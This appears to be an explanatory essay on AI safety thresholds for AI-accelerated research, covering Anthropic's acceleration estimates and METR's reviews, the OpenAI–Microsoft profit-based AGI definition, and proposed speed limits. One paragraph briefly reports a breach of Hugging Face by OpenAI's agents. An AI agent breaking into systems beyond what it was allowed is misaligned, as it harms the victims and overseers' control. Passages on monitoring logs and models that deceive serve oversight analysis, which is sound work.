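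In the June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic judged Mythos 5 to be well below Anthropic's human engineers at AI research and on the expected trend of improvement. Its August risk report still put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed that section with access to the unredacted report. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) recounts that METR calculated that the report's private figures implied a factor of 1.97, and thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by July 15. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not.

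On the baseline in Anthropic's example, a factor of 1.97 would multiply effective scale by about 76 in a year, compared with 81 for a full doubling. Benchmark trends that can give anything from 1.86 to 4.3 are far too imprecise to distinguish the two.

In a broader assessment published on November 5, METR found that Anthropic was developing AI around twice as quickly as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). The policy's test is similar, but it compares progress with a baseline without significant help from AI, and AI may already have been helping a year earlier. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, said many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research, but said it was hard to tell exactly how much.

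In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated November 9, Anthropic said it didn't consider that model to have met the threshold, though the assessment was uncertain. On November 10, in a filing for its stock-market listing, it said it had determined the threshold was met, "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the card concerns a single model and the filing concerns the direction of the company's research.

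The word "expect" made the second answer possible. Like the locked-in reading of transformative AI, it lets a company declare a change before the change is complete, but it is a weaker requirement because people can expect things that are far from certain. Zinner notes that the filing names no future models and gives neither a size nor a date for the acceleration. Without those details, nobody outside the company can score the forecast.

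Anthropic also withheld some of the evidence. METR says redactions prevented it from publishing material that included forecasts of how future models will perform. McCandlish defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and might show other developers how to go faster, which would worsen the risks METR was worried about. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

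Meeting the threshold doesn't oblige Anthropic to stop. The company plans to do ambitious security research, log all critical AI development, have other AI systems search the logs for signs of trouble, and systematically test its models' behaviour. It also recommends that any developer that meets the threshold make a strong argument that its models have no dangerous goals and that even malicious insiders couldn't use them to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic says it can't commit to following these recommendations on its own, because it might then fall behind developers with weaker protections.

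### Leading the work without doubling the pace

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work as of August, up from under 1 percent in February. People still supervised that work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. Such a steep rise seems hard to reconcile with a risk report, published in August, that put the acceleration below twofold.

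The share describes who directs the work, while the acceleration test describes how fast AI improves. Suppose Claude took over 26 percent of a project and did that part instantly, while the rest took as long as before. The project would take 74 percent of the original time, so it would go 1 ÷ 0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast. If Claude led its part but took as long as the people it replaced, the share would be the same, but the project would be no faster.

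This calculation doesn't set an upper limit on Anthropic's acceleration, since Claude may also speed up work that people lead. In principle, AI could double the pace of research without leading any of it. The share can also rise without research getting faster if Claude leads additional low-priority experiments that nobody would otherwise have run.

Code output shows a similar gap. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, warns that this doesn't mean eight times as much research, because coding is only part of the job. He calculates that if the new code is as good and concise as the old, standard economic models all imply that coding agents alone more than doubled researchers' output. He presents this as his own opinion and notes that others at METR disagree. Even if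 he is right, a doubling of researchers' output could leave the rate of progress well short of double if experiments still have to wait for computers.

The ratings may also contain systematic errors because Anthropic's models made them. A model might credit Claude with leading a project when a person had made the one decision that mattered. Researchers could check this by asking people who worked on a random sample of the projects to rate them without seeing the model's answers. This would make the share more reliable, but the share still wouldn't measure speed.

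### The profit test for AGI

The same choice of verb mattered commercially in OpenAI's partnership with Microsoft. Under the original terms, Microsoft would have lost access to OpenAI's newest technology once OpenAI achieved AGI. In December 2024 The Information reported that the companies had agreed on a financial definition of AGI in 2023. Under that definition, OpenAI would reach AGI when it had developed systems with the capability to generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion.

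According to The Information, OpenAI only had to build systems capable of earning $100 billion, though people often retell this as a rule that it had to earn the money. A company that was losing money might therefore, in principle, have met the test.

It also made the test harder to apply. An accountant could confirm that a company had earned $100 billion, but anyone judging whether a system could earn that much would have to make assumptions about prices, running costs, the time period and the strength of competitors. Profit is a poor measure of ability, even in a contract that uses the word "capability", because OpenAI's system could do the same work and earn almost nothing if a rival gave away an equally good one.

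Reports differed on who would decide, though in each account the decision fell to a party with a great deal of money at stake. The Information said the decision was at the reasonable discretion of OpenAI's board. WIRED reported in June 2025 that one provision let the board declare AGI on its own, but that Microsoft had to agree before OpenAI could claim to have passed the profit test.

OpenAI and Microsoft announced new terms in October 2025. An independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Microsoft would have rights to OpenAI's models and products, including models developed after AGI, until 2032. OpenAI would keep sharing revenue with Microsoft until the panel confirmed AGI. In April 2026 the companies changed the terms again, so that these payments would continue until 2030, up to a total limit, whatever progress OpenAI's technology made.

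### Triggering early or waiting for a record

A safety threshold can't simply use a date, because nobody knows when the danger will begin. Its drafters have to weigh evidence that comes late against evidence that is uncertain. For example, Anthropic warned investors in an October 2026 filing that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had occurred. In another filing a week later, it added that this had already happened.

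OpenAI's lagging indicator would probably trigger later still. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* calculates that about three years of effective progress could accumulate first. That figure follows if "several months" means about seven, since seven months at five times the normal pace give 35 months of progress. The post also objects that OpenAI hasn't defined a generation of improvement or said how many months count as several.

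The objection that a "has" clause triggers too late is less serious if the leading indicator works. When a framework accepts either kind of evidence, the "has" clause can't delay a trigger that the "can" clause has already set off, and it can catch abilities that testers missed. But if OpenAI has no reliable way to recognise a superhuman research agent, the "has" clause may be the only trigger that works.

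Tests of ability have also been hard to apply. Before the 2026 rewrite, one of Anthropic's thresholds was the ability to fully automate entry-level AI research. In February 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't crossed it, but admitted that ruling it out was becoming harder and required "assessments that are more subjective than we would like". METR (2026) then reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report and found that it didn't adequately support its conclusion. METR thought a survey of how staff used the model provided little evidence, partly because the sample was small and people are bad at giving calibrated answers to such questions. It also thought the argument overlooked the possibility of AI substantially speeding up research before it could do all of it.

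Wording a threshold as "can" has worked better in cybersecurity, where OpenAI's Critical threshold includes a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. In August 2026 OpenAI said that its forthcoming model Astra had performed well enough in preliminary tests that it could not rule out this level. Astra played no part in the recent breach of the AI company Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, so a threshold requiring an actual attack would not have applied to it. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI kept a significant number of Astra and cyber-related research workloads paused until they could meet a tougher security standard.

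The case for "can" is strongest where the precaution is security against theft. A thief could steal a model on the day its training ends, before its developer has used it, and put it to work. A threshold that applies only once the model "has been used" to accelerate research leaves it less protected until then. Google's alert thresholds reduce this problem if its tests detect the ability.

"Has" is easier to defend when the danger is that AI research will move too fast for people to oversee, because the pace of research is then part of the threat. A company can measure that pace before the wider economy changes, so this realized effect can still be a useful prerequisite. But the measurement is less objective than "has" suggests. Anthropic has to estimate how fast progress would have been without AI and then decide how much of the difference AI caused, and neither number is on the public record.

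Both companies have since proposed rules that avoid part of this problem. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published in November 2026, suggests basing shared thresholds on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, alongside other evaluations. A developer can calculate perplexity without waiting for any effect on the world. Someone would still have to decide which score is dangerous, and two models with the same score might differ greatly in their ability to deceive people or plan against them.

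Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has instead introduced a delay that applies to every new frontier model. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that Anthropic will wait 14 days before using such a model to improve future ones. The wait begins when the model is finished, so nobody has to show that it can accelerate research or has done so. Amodei also recommended a wait of 60 to 90 days and said that Anthropic might lengthen its own.
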